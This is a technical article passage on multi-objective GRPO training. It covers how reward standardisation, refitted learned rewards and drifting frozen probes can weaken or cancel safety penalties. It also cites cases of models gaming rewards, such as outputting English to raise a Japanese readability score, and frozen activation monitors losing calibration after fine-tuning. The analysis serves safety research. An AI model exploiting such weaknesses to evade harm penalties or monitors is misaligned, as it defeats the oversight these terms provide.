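Suppose the policy writes ten answers to the sedative question, nine cautious and one reckless. At k = 1 each cautious answer totals 1 and the reckless one totals −1. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.6, so under joint standardisation the reckless answer's advantage is (−1 − 0.8) / 0.6 = −3. At k = 3 each cautious answer totals 3 and the reckless one totals 5. The mean is 3.2 and the standard deviation is again 0.6, so the reckless answer's advantage is (5 − 3.2) / 0.6 = +3.

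If the learned reward and the harm are standardised separately, the reckless answer is 3 standard deviations above the group's mean on both. With a weight of 1 on the reward and 4 on the harm, its advantage is 3 − 4 × 3 = −9. Tripling the learned rewards triples both the answer's distance from the mean and the standard deviation, so the advantage stays at −9.

| Reward scale k | Cautious total | Reckless total | Reckless advantage, joint | Reckless advantage, separate |
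|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 | −9 |
| 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 | −3 | −9 |
| 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.3 | +3 | −9 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | +3 | −9 |

Joint standardisation therefore doesn't protect against rescaling, and it removes the warning signs. At k = 1.9 the cautious answer leads by only 0.2 points, but training pushes against the reckless answer as hard as it did at k = 1. A drift charge made the change gradual when training used raw scores, but with standardised scores the flip at k = 2 is abrupt even with the charge. A heavier penalty doesn't make training push harder either. At k = 1, raising β from 4 to 400 leaves the advantage at −3.

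Separate standardisation protects against rescaling, but the weight of 4 no longer means 4 points of reward per unit of harm. It now means 4 standard deviations of reward per standard deviation of harm. In this group, the reckless answer loses at any weight above 1, whatever the value of k. Gradient balancing gave the multiplier the same threshold.

### When harm is rare, universal or slight

The drawback of separate standardisation is that the penalty on an answer depends on the other answers in its group. If a fraction f of the answers have a harm cost of 1 and the rest have 0, each harmful answer's standardised harm is

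√((1 − f) / f)

Before weighting, the normalised penalty for a harmful answer is 3 when one answer in ten is harmful, 1 when five are, and 1/3 when nine are. With a weight of 4, the same harmful answer loses 12 points in the first group and 1.3 in the last, although neither the harm scorer nor the weight has changed. In the last group, the safety term acts mainly by giving the one cautious answer a bonus of 12 points.

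If no answer in the group is harmful, harm doesn't vary and the safety term contributes nothing. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, give the probability that a group contains both kinds of answer when each answer is harmful with probability p:

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Chance that an answer is harmful | Groups of ten with a safety signal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 65% |
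| 1% | 9.6% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% |

Some of this fading is harmless, because a policy that is rarely reckless needs less correction. But the learned reward still updates the same network at full strength in all the other groups, which can change how the network answers the sedative question.

The formula also gives 9.6% when the policy is reckless 99% of the time. If all ten answers are reckless, subtracting the group mean cancels the penalty, however large it is, and the learned reward alone determines which of them training reinforces. Joint standardisation has the same problem. Bigger groups help under either method. At a harm rate of 1%, the share of groups with a safety signal rises from 3.9% with four answers per group to 27.5% with 32.

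Zheng and colleagues observed the fading in mathematics training with two terms, one for correct answers and one for staying under 4,000 tokens. They measured each term's signal by adding up its squared advantages. Late in training, when nearly every answer was short enough, the length term's signal under separate standardisation was less than 4% of the correctness term's. Their remedy multiplies a term's advantages by

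√(largest share of groups in which any term varies / share in which this term varies)

with a cap of 5. On one model, two versions of this method reached 99% length compliance after 59 and 66 steps, compared with 111 without it. On another they took 50 and 56 steps instead of 142. Zheng and colleagues didn't test a harm term. If harm occurred in 1% of answers and the learned reward varied in every group, the correction would be about 3.2. At 0.1% it would be about 10, so the cap would apply.

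The opposite problem arises when harm varies only slightly. Suppose all ten answers are safe, but a learned scorer gives nine of them a harm of 0.01 and the other 0.02. The last answer's standardised harm is 3, the same as if it had been reckless, and it loses 12 points. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that separate standardisation in effect divides each term's weight by that term's standard deviation on the prompt, so a term that barely varies gets a very large weight. They add a small constant, 0.0001, to the divisor to prevent division by zero, but it makes little difference here. A yes-or-no harm score avoids this problem because it either varies substantially within a group or not at all.

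### Evidence from translation and tool use

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows how strongly joint standardisation favours whichever term varies most. If the terms are uncorrelated, the correlation between a term and the advantage equals the term's standard deviation divided by that of the sum. Two terms with standard deviations of 1 and 5 therefore have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage. MO-GRPO standardises each term separately and weights them equally, which makes both correlations 0.71. Ichihara and colleagues also prove that adding a constant to any reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves MO-GRPO's ranking of answers unchanged.

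Three small language models were trained to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one score for accuracy and another for readability, which varied more. Under joint standardisation, a Llama model raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 by writing in English, because the score penalised difficult Japanese words. Its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, preferred the trained model to the original in 35.6% of comparisons. With MO-GRPO, readability rose to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66, and the judge preferred the trained model in 68.8% of comparisons.

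The same thing happened with Chinese. After joint standardisation, 68.7% of the Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% under MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues then added a large fixed penalty for output in the wrong language, which cut these figures to 1.2% and 0.6%. The fixed penalty worked well with both methods, but someone had to notice the failure before they could write a rule against it.

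In another test, one reward came from a model that favoured long answers and the other from matching a reference length. Joint standardisation raised the first reward but lowered the second. MO-GRPO left both close to their starting values, which Ichihara and colleagues regard as the right outcome for conflicting goals. This protects the weaker term, but the model also learned very little. The researchers acknowledge that equal weights can be a problem when one goal matters more, citing safety and style as an example.

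They also tried computing each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and keeping them fixed. This worked almost as well, which suggests that a sensible scale matters more than recomputing it for every group. They warn that these statistics differ between kinds of text, which can make learning unstable. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), a project that trains a medical model, similarly fixes each reward's mean and standard deviation before training, using many answers sampled from the initial policy.

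Fixed statistics avoid both the fluctuating penalty and the inflation of tiny harm scores. But they remove k only if the developers remeasure them after every refit. If a new reward model doubles every score and the developers keep the old standard deviation, the standardised rewards double too.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, have a different objection to joint standardisation, because it can give the same advantage to answers that earn different total rewards. If there are two answers and two yes-or-no rewards, and one answer earns neither reward, the other gets an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one or both. Their method, GDPO, standardises each reward separately before adding them, which gives 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both. It then standardises the sums across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

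On a tool-calling task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and used the correct format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% under joint standardisation. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, another model of that size got 29.4% right with GDPO and 23.1% with joint standardisation. The share of its answers over the length limit was also lower with GDPO, at 6.5% compared with 10.8%.

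Liu and colleagues found that changing a reward's weight often did not change its priority. In mathematics training, they lowered the length term's weight from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, and the share of overlong AIME answers hardly changed under either method. It rose clearly only at 0.25. Keeping answers short was so much easier than solving the problems that the model learned to do it almost regardless of the weight. A safety term can likewise be much easier or much harder to satisfy than a learned reward, so its assigned weight is a poor guide to its priority.

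Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better. With GDPO, this raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7% on a seven-billion-parameter model, though overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. In the sedative example, the same rule would give the learned reward only to safe answers. The reckless answer would get 0 and the cautious one k, so the cautious answer would score higher at every positive k. This depends on where the reward's zero lies. If k were 1 and a refit subtracted 2 from every score, the cautious answer would get −1 while the reckless answer still got 0, so the reckless answer would score higher. To prevent this, developers would have to replace a harmful answer's reward with the lowest possible score instead of zero.

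### Constrained GRPO

Whether raising a multiplier λ has the intended effect depends on standardisation, as Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found when they combined GRPO with multipliers. They work out what joint standardisation does to each weight. If σ_j is the standard deviation of term j within a group and σ_S is that of the weighted sum, then

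effective weight of term j = λ_j · σ_j / σ_S

Here, a term's effective weight is the weight on its standardised score. In the group of ten sedative answers at k = 1, σ is 0.6 for the reward, 0.3 for harm and 0.6 for the sum. Written weights of 1 for the reward and 4 for harm therefore become effective weights of 1 and 2. At k = 3 the effective weights are 3 and 2, so the reward outweighs harm. At k = 1.9 the two terms almost cancel, σ_S falls to 0.06, and the effective weights are 19 and 20.

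Within a single group, the shared divisor σ_S is the same for every term, so it cancels out of any ratio between them. Doubling the multiplier on one constraint therefore doesn't change how the reward compares with another constraint. Girgis and colleagues argue that it does, and that the divisor makes the constraints interfere with each other, but this is wrong within a group. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) describe the divisor correctly in *CorrGRPO*, as a scaling factor that preserves the relative reward weights.

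Joint standardisation also changes the balance between the terms in standardised units. A written ratio of 1 to λ becomes σ_r to λσ_c, which varies from group to group. Whether this is a distortion depends on what the weights mean. Olaleye and colleagues point out that if the weights are exchange rates between raw scores, joint standardisation preserves them and separate standardisation doesn't.

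The other change is in the balance between groups, because each has its own divisor. Raising λ changes σ_S wherever harm varies, and with it the size of the reward's contribution there. In the sedative group at k = 3, raising λ from 4 to 5 brings the two totals closer together, which halves σ_S and doubles the reward's contribution. Once the penalty outweighs the reward, raising λ further increases σ_S and shrinks that contribution. Groups in which harm doesn't vary are unaffected. In the extreme case only one term varies, and its weight disappears altogether. Suppose the reward has a weight of 0.01 and every answer is equally safe. The advantage is then

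0.01 · (r − mean of r) / (0.01 · σ_r) = (r − mean of r) / σ_r

The reward acts as if its weight were 1, whereas under separate standardisation it would keep its weight of 0.01. Girgis and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it would explain much of what they observed.

### Too much safety in a grid, too little on the road

Their simplest experiment used a 10-by-10 grid in which an agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal. A fifth of the squares were lava, and each step onto one incurred a cost. The agent also had a battery that drained as it moved, with a cost whenever the charge fell below 10%. Both kinds of violation had a limit of 1%.

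Here joint standardisation enforced safety too strongly. Both violation rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. Learning was also less stable across the five runs. With separate standardisation, the violation rates rose towards their limits as the multipliers adjusted, and the agent reached the goal more reliably by using the risk it was allowed. In a test with fixed weights, a lava weight of just 0.01 reduced lava visits almost to their minimum under joint standardisation, whereas under separate standardisation they fell gradually as the weight increased.

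The disappearing weight fits this pattern. The agent trained on groups of eight attempts, and whenever all eight reached the goal or all eight missed it, the reward was constant and even a tiny lava weight had its full effect.

On NAVSIM-v2, a driving benchmark, the error was in the opposite direction. Girgis and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model to imitate human driving, then applied reinforcement learning with groups of 16 planned trajectories. The benchmark's score is an average of measures such as progress and comfort, multiplied by four yes-or-no checks: no at-fault collision, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights. Failing any check makes the score zero. The model almost always obeyed traffic lights, so the constrained versions put limits on the other three checks, with a target of 99% compliance.

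The table shows results on difficult real scenes and on synthetic scenes that start with the car slightly out of position. "Hard gates" means using the benchmark's own score as the reward. The tuned weights put 0.8 on the drivable area and only 0.05 on progress and comfort.

| Training | Drivable-area compliance, real scenes | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.789 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
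| Hard gates | 0.800 | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Equal fixed weights, joint | 0.625 | 0.445 | 0.347 |
| Equal fixed weights, separate | 0.661 | 0.490 | 0.370 |
| Tuned fixed weights, joint | 0.643 | 0.463 | 0.350 |
| Tuned fixed weights, separate | 0.765 | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Multipliers, joint | 0.887 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Multipliers, separate | 0.928 | 0.774 | 0.516 |

Every version with fixed weights drove worse than the model it started from, and so did the version with hard gates. Multipliers improved the score on real scenes with either kind of standardisation, but clearly improved it on synthetic scenes only with separate standardisation.

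During joint training, the multiplier on the drivable area came close to its maximum of 1 and the weight on the driving reward approached zero. Compliance still stayed below its target, and the car's progress, which increases that reward, kept rising for much of the run. This would be expected if many groups contained 16 trajectories that all stayed on the drivable area or all left it, because standardisation would cancel the reward's tiny weight in those groups. With fixed weights, moving most of the weight to the drivable area also had less effect under joint standardisation, raising compliance by 0.018, compared with 0.104 under separate standardisation.

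With multipliers and separate standardisation, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps. When collisions increased around step 2,500, the multipliers moved weight to the collision constraint. Even so, drivable-area compliance on the test scenes reached only 92.8%. An older algorithm, which uses a second network instead of group comparisons, was also trained with multipliers. It scored 0.737 on real scenes and 0.536 on synthetic ones, the best synthetic result of any trained model. GRPO's main advantage here is that it doesn't need the second network.

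The poor result for hard gates is weak evidence about masks and shields, because those remove unsafe actions, while a gate leaves the actions available and sets their reward to zero. Under a gate, a trajectory that breaks two rules gets the same reward as one that breaks only one rule, so the policy isn't rewarded for partial improvement. If all 16 trajectories in a group fail a check, they all get zero reward and the policy learns nothing from them.

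Girgis and colleagues also trained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward favoured short solutions, while correctness and two formatting rules were constraints. The target for correctness was 75%, 90% or 95%, depending on the model's size. The table shows the proportion of test answers that were correct.

| Model size (parameters) | GDPO | Multipliers, joint | Multipliers, separate |
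|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.629 | 0.640 | 0.712 |
| 3 billion | 0.770 | 0.751 | 0.802 |
| 7 billion | 0.768 | 0.731 | 0.887 |

For the largest model, joint standardisation cut the average solution to 120 tokens, compared with 257 for separate standardisation, and lowered correctness by 16 percentage points. The reward had again outweighed a constraint meant to limit it. Girgis and colleagues report that the models met all the targets on the training problems, so the shortfalls on the test also reflect a failure to generalise.

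Their multipliers always sum to 1, so if one constraint is impossible to satisfy, its multiplier keeps growing and takes weight away from all the others. Girgis and colleagues warn that this can stall training completely.

### A robot trained on separately standardised harm

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies this approach to a robot arm that follows spoken-style instructions using camera images. The arm practises inside a learned video simulator to avoid damaging collisions during training. One network estimates whether the arm is completing the task, and another estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step. The harm for an attempt is the average of its 16 highest collision probabilities. Training standardises reward and harm separately within groups of 16 attempts, and uses a multiplier intended to hold average harm at 0.2.

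In simulated tests with obstacles near the target object, the arm completed 53.3% of tasks without a collision, compared with 45.0% for the best competing method and 39.0% for the model before reinforcement learning. With obstacles elsewhere along its path, a placement not used in training, it did about as well as the best competing method (49.6% against 49.5%). In a small number of trials on real robots, it completed 70% of tasks safely.

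These results don't show how much separate standardisation contributed, because *SafeDojo* didn't test joint standardisation. The adjustable multiplier added little. On one task, fixing it at its starting value reduced safe success from 48% to 46% and raised overall success from 60% to 68%. The starting value mattered much more. Safe success was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates. With a step size of 0.05 and a limit of 0.2, the multiplier could fall by at most 0.01 per update.

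The final policy's predicted harm averaged 0.10, well under its limit. *SafeDojo* notes that this doesn't establish that the real robot satisfies the original safety constraint, since both the simulator and the harm scorer are learned.

### Conflicting results

Researchers disagree about how well separate standardisation works. *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on mathematics with a length limit. The models averaged 13% and 15% accuracy with GDPO, compared with 39% and 46% with joint standardisation. Nearly all the answers from the GDPO-trained models met the length limit, so these models had apparently learned to sacrifice accuracy to keep their answers short.

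Separate standardisation may not have caused the collapse. When Jiang, Song and colleagues used it without GDPO's extra step of standardising across the batch, accuracy was 39% and 45%. Liu and colleagues had found that omitting this step sometimes made training fail. In Zheng and colleagues' mathematics experiments, GDPO came within 1.4 points of joint standardisation's accuracy on all three models and produced fewer overlong answers. In programming tests by Hu and colleagues, the two methods scored within 0.2 points of each other on three models, and GDPO scored 1.6 points higher on the fourth. The collapse therefore seems to depend on the set-up, perhaps on the starting models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions.

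Another option is to subtract the group mean without dividing by anything. Liu and colleagues report that this produced no correctly formatted answers in their tool-calling test. In translation, though, it beat joint standardisation in four of the five comparisons that Ichihara and colleagues made with GPT-4o-mini as judge. It wouldn't solve the rescaling problem, because the reckless answer's advantage would change from −1.8 at k = 1 to +1.8 at k = 3.

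DVAO, the method that Jiang, Song and colleagues propose, has the same weakness. It standardises each term separately but then multiplies its weight by its standard deviation, so that terms with more variation count for more. The two operations cancel, leaving

A = (weighted sum of raw scores − its group mean) / (weighted sum of the standard deviations)

DVAO achieved the best balance of accuracy and length in its own tests, but it again lets the raw scales of reward and harm determine how they trade off. In the sedative group, the reckless answer's advantage rises from −1 at k = 1 to +0.6 at k = 3. A method that gives more influence to terms that vary more will also give more influence to a learned reward whose scale has grown.

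Olaleye and colleagues tried to correct for overlap between terms. If two rewards usually rise and fall together, adding them counts their shared variation twice. Their method removes the correlation before applying the weights, which can turn a positive weight negative. With weights a and b, where a is the larger, training starts to push the other reward down once the correlation between them exceeds

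2ab / (a² + b²)

In one mathematics test, correctness had a weight of 1 and correct formatting had a weight of 0.3, so the threshold for the correlation was 0.55. The actual correlation was about 0.98, and the formatting score fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. The same reversal could happen to a frozen safety score that had the smaller weight and usually agreed with the learned reward.

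## Learned parts that cancel or mute the frozen term

Standardising reward and harm separately stops the reward's scale from affecting the balance between them, but a refit can also make the learned part reward harm. This is likely when developers fit the learned part to data with the frozen penalty already included in the score.

### Fitting the total score

Suppose the developers ask raters which sedative answer is better overall, and 73% choose the reckless one. The developers then fit the learned reward so that the total score, including the frozen penalty, matches these choices. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 73% preference corresponds to a 1-point lead in total score. The penalty subtracts 4 points from the reckless answer, so its learned reward must be 5 points higher than the other answer's. If the developers raise β to 40 before fitting, the lead in learned reward becomes 41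 points, and the reckless answer still wins by 1.

No penalty weight β is large enough to stop the learned part from cancelling the frozen term. If the reward model can represent any multiple of the harm cost, it can reach the same total scores with β at 40 as with β at 4. The best-fitting total is therefore the same in both cases, and β affects only how the fit divides that total between the learned and frozen parts.

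The raters' judgements decide how the system treats harm, and the frozen penalty adds nothing to them. The fit has no built-in preference for harm. If only 12% of raters chose the reckless answer, the total would score it 2 points lower at any β, and the learned reward would make up the difference if the penalty were too small.

Stopping the fit early preserves part of the penalty, but the fit also pushes harder against a larger penalty. If the fit starts from the old lead of 2, the model with β at 4 predicts that 12% of raters will choose the reckless answer. The pull on the scores is the gap between the observed and predicted shares, or 0.61 per comparison. With β at 40, the model predicts almost 0% and the pull is 0.73.

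Regularisation also preserves part of the frozen term's effect. If the developers add 0.01 times the squared learned score to the loss, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* does, the reckless answer's total lead shrinks to 0.88 at a β of 4 and to 0.12 at a β of 40. The cautious answer wins only when the penalty is very large, with β above about 46.

Robotics researchers deliberately fit a learned term together with a fixed one. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) adds a learned residual to a fixed prior reward and fits the sum to human preferences with the Bradley–Terry model. The residual network receives the prior's value as an input, so it can easily correct a prior that people disagree with. If the prior were a safety penalty, the same input would make the penalty easy to cancel.

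The learned part is also dangerous to reuse. Suppose another team takes the reward model fitted with a β of 40 and pairs it with a penalty of 4. The reckless answer then wins by 37 points, because the reward model still compensates for the original, larger penalty.

### Rescaling and cancellation together

A refit can stretch the reward and add credit for harm at the same time. If the learned reward changes from r to k · r + b · c, the objective becomes

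k · r + b · c − β · c = k · [r − ((β − b) / k) · c]

A fixed weight of β therefore acts like a weight of (β − b)/k on the original reward. In the fit above, k stays at 1, and b is 3 when β is 4 and 39 when β is 40, so the effective weight is 1 in both cases.

A multiplier can compensate for the refit. If a multiplier of λ held harm at its limit beforehand, the multiplier must be kλ + b afterwards. In the sedative example without a drift charge, that is 2k + b.

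| k | b | Effective weight of β = 4 | Required multiplier | Better answer at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | Cautious |
| 1.5 | 0 | 2.7 | 3 | Cautious |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | Cautious |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 4.5 | Reckless |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 | Reckless |
| 1 | 5 | −1 | 7 | Reckless |

Setting either k or b to 1.5 alone does not change the outcome, but setting both does. Rescaling cannot cause the failures in the last two rows, because the effective weight stays above zero however large k becomes, and a harmful answer still scores lower than an equally helpful safe one. When b equals β, the penalty disappears, and when b is larger than β, the system earns reward for harm itself.

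Neither b nor k can weaken a correct hard constraint, because every remaining answer has a harm cost c of zero, so b · c is zero too.

A limit on average harm also holds, but the policy may do more harm within it. Suppose that on another question the harmful answer is 1 point less helpful than the safe one, and the limit is 0.1. Without a drift penalty, the original policy never gives the harmful answer, and the multiplier stays at zero. Once b exceeds 1, the harmful answer has the higher learned reward, so training raises its probability to 10%, where average harm reaches the limit. The users who receive it are harmed and also get a less helpful answer.

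Separate standardisation also limits the damage, because as b grows, the standardised reward approaches the standardised harm cost but can't exceed it in overall size. With weights of 1 on reward and 4 on harm, cancellation can therefore remove at most a quarter of the penalty in any group where harm varies.

### Cancellation observed in a trained model

The clearest observed case comes from research on dataset bias, not safety. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) wanted to stop language models from relying on misleading clues in their training data. They first trained a simple model that used only such a clue, then froze it. Next they added its log-probabilities to those of a second model, and trained the second model so that the sum predicted the right label. Since the frozen model already supplied what the clue could contribute, the second model should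 have learned something else. At test time they used the second model alone.

One of their tests used pairs of sentences and asked whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They added a digit to the start of the second sentence. In 80% of the examples the digit matched the correct label nine times out of ten, and in the other 20% it was random. A marker at the end of the sentence showed which kind of example it was, but the frozen model received only the digit. If well calibrated, it would always give the matching label a probability of about 79%, which is 2 points higher in log-probability than either alternative.

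On the examples with random digits, the second model gave the digit's label an average probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would give it 33%. Clark and colleagues found that the second model had used the marker to detect when the frozen model was likely to be wrong, and had learned to subtract the frozen model's output from its own.

During training, subtracting the frozen model's lead of 2 points improved the combined prediction, because that lead was pure noise on those examples. But the subtraction remained when the researchers removed the frozen model at test time, which lowered accuracy to 71.9%, compared with 75.8% for a version that didn't over-compensate.

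A frozen harm scorer can be wrong in the same way. If it gives a high harm score to ordinary chemistry homework, a reward model that cancels the penalty there is correcting a real mistake. But the fit can't distinguish a scorer's error from raters liking a harmful answer, because both appear in the data as people choosing a penalized answer.

The version that avoided over-compensating had a learned gate, a number g(x) that multiplies the frozen model's contribution on each example:

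combined score = log p + g(x) · log b

Here p and b are the probabilities from the second model and the frozen model. The gate can't be negative, so it can't reverse the frozen model, but it can go to zero. It averaged 0.00 on the random-digit examples and 1.91 on the others. This was intended, since the gate switched the frozen model off only where that model was unreliable.

On two reading tasks, however, the gate stayed close to zero everywhere and the second model absorbed the misleading clue itself. In one of them, a test with distractor sentences added to each passage, the gate averaged 0.13. The model scored 42.3, no better than ordinary training at 42.5. Clark and colleagues then added a penalty to the loss:

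w · H(softmax(g(x) · log b))

H is entropy, which is highest when all options are equally likely. A gate of zero makes the frozen model's contribution uniform, so the penalty pushes the gate upwards. The average gate rose to 5.16 and the score rose to 51.8. On the other task, which tested question types missing from training, the average gate rose from 0.25 to 5.01 and accuracy rose from 41.2% to 47.8%.

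These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Clark and colleagues chose the penalty's strength using the test data. The penalty also lowered the score on ordinary passages from 80.6 to 75.9.

A learned gate on a harm penalty would be risky for the same reason. If the learned lead stays at 2 and the developers fit the gate to raters who choose the reckless answer 73% of the time, then 2 − 4g = 1 and the gate settles at 0.25. At a β of 40, it settles at 0.025. An entropy penalty or a minimum value would keep the gate open, but the learned reward could still cancel the harm penalty by addition. The second model did this in the version without a gate, where the frozen model always had its full weight.

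In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) applied the gated method to a task closer to safety, training a detector not to treat swear words as proof that a tweet was toxic. The method greatly reduced false alarms on tweets containing swear words, but overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%. Two other frozen models, based on mentions of minority identities, were only 63% and 67% accurate, and the researchers left them out because the combined system could hardly use them. Training tends to give a frozen part influence when it helps predict the data, which is a poor criterion for a safety term meant to override some of the data.

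### What demonstrations leave undetermined

Developers can also learn a reward from behaviour instead of comparisons, using inverse reinforcement learning. They observe an expert and look for a reward that would make the expert's choices optimal. If the expert was also respecting a known harm limit, part of the behaviour is due to the limit, and the method has to separate the limit's effect from the reward's.

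*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) works out when this is possible. Its smallest example has two actions whose rewards differ by 2, the same gap as in the sedative example, so it can be described in those terms. Without a harm limit, an expert with an even reference model and a drift weight of 1 would give the reckless answer 88% of the time. A harm limit of 0.75 lowers that to 75%.

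An observer who ignored the limit would infer a reward gap of log 3, or about 1.10. An observer who knows about the limit can rule out any smaller gap but no larger one. A gap of 2, 10 or 1,000 would lead to the same 75%, because the limit stops the expert there.

Their general theorem covers tasks with many steps. With entropy regularisation, a reward explains the expert's behaviour exactly when it has the form

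reward inferred without limits + shaping + b₁ · c₁ + b₂ · c₂ + …

where each b is zero or positive, and is zero unless the expert is exactly at the corresponding limit. Shaping means adding a bonus for reaching a situation and charging it back on leaving, so that it never affects which policy is best. In a one-step task it is just a constant added to every score.

The learned reward can therefore absorb a known cost only where the limit was binding. We can infer how much the harmful option is worth from an expert who stays well below the limit, but only a lower bound on its worth from one who is held at the limit.

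With a binding limit, the data do not determine b, so its value may depend on the algorithm's starting point or regularisation. This differs from fitting a total score with a fixed penalty, where the data do determine b, and b offsets the penalty exactly as far as the raters require.

An arbitrary b doesn't matter while the developers keep the same limit and environment, because all the fitted rewards lead to the same policy. If either changes, the rewards can lead to different policies. If the developers loosen the limit to 0.9, a gap of 1.10 still gives 75% reckless answers, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 10 gives the full 90%. If they replace the limit with a frozen penalty of 4, the cautious answer scores higher under the first two rewards and the reckless answer scores higher under the third. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learned reward transfers to every harm limit and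 to all slightly different environments only if the method recovers the true reward up to a constant.

They also give a condition that guarantees this. Suppose the reward must be a weighted sum of chosen features. If no reward of that form, other than zero, can be built from shaping and the harm costs, there is no room for b. For linear features, this is a condition on the ranks of two matrices:

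rank[features, shaping and costs] = rank[features] + rank[shaping and costs]

The sedative example shows why it works. Suppose the cautious, useful and reckless answers have harm costs of 0, 0 and 1, and the reward depends only on completeness, which is 1, 2 and 3. The two safe answers have the same harm cost, so the expert's preference between them reveals the weight on completeness. That weight also determines the reckless answer's reward. If the developers add a feature for "gives a schedule of a few days", which only the reckless answer has, the condition fails because the new feature has the same values as the harm cost.

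Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the condition in a grid of 36 squares with two restricted areas. They compared a class of rewards with features only for the edge squares, which met the condition, with a larger class that had a feature for every square and did not. For each class, they learned a reward under the limits, removed the limits, and measured how far the resulting behaviour differed from the expert's on a scale from 0 to 2. The difference was about 0.0000001 for the smaller class and 0.02 for the larger one. When the method ignored the limits during learning, the differences were 0.24 and 0.28, because the learned rewards had to reproduce the effect of the limits, and that effect remained after the limits were removed.

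The condition rarely holds for language models. A large reward model that takes the whole answer as input can represent almost anything the harm scorer can, including the harm cost or something close to it.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that different combinations of reward and constraint can produce the same demonstrations, so something has to be fixed in advance. Some methods assume that the reward is known and learn only the constraint. That doesn't help developers who froze the harm term because they needed to learn the reward.

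Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that when many rewards fit the data, most methods pick one arbitrarily and treat it as the true one. They propose instead choosing the option whose largest loss across all those rewards is smallest. If that loss is still too large, the developers need more data. For a frozen penalty, this would mean choosing a weight that works for the largest plausible reward gap. In the example above, the data don't limit the size of that gap, so the developers would have to set a limit themselves, as they do when they bound the reward.

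### Frozen output layers on features that keep learning

The harm cost itself has been fixed so far, but "frozen" can describe a scorer that is only partly frozen. A common harm scorer is a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a language model. For a linear probe the score is

c(x) = w · h(x) + constant

where h(x) is the list of activations, also called features. A developer can freeze w and the constant while the model that produces h keeps learning. The weights then stay the same, but the scores they produce change.

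Suppose one feature of the sedative answers tracks danger. It is 1 for the reckless answer and 0 for the cautious one, and the probe gives it a weight of 1. If later training shrinks the feature to 0.4 on the reckless answer, the penalty falls from 4 to 1.6. The reckless answer then scores 1.4, above the cautious answer's 1, even though β and the probe have not changed.

This drift is common after fine-tuning. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested frozen probes using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosive positive example scores higher than a negative one. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices, caused a large drop in AUC in 43% of cases. A variant that trains on a compressed model caused a large drop in 54%, though compression alone rarely did. Probes for private information failed most often, while probes for whether the model refuses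 or complies were comparatively stable.

A probe can also fail even when its AUC barely changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with an updated version. AUC changed by at most 0.0058 across the 18 main comparisons, but the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless prompts flagged) rose from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case. The rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by at least half in one.

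Like accuracy on comparisons, AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change if an update raises every harm score by the same amount. A fixed penalty isn't affected either, since it compares answers with each other. But a threshold or a harm limit would become stricter if the scores rose and looser if they fell.

Shire and Kim found that developers can restore the false-alarm rate without new labels by keeping the harmless prompts originally used to set the threshold, scoring them with the updated model and choosing a new threshold. In one set of nine comparisons, this brought the average rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The stored prompts need protection, however. When the researchers replaced 1% of them with harmful prompts chosen to score highly, the new threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

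Another repair maps the new features back onto the old ones. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) fitted such a map from pairs of activations, also without labels, and restored the probe's performance in all nine cases tested. Shire and Kim found that such repairs preserved AUC but often left the false-alarm rate wrong. With one type of map, the rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case. Developers who use a probe to enforce a limit therefore need to reset its threshold as well.

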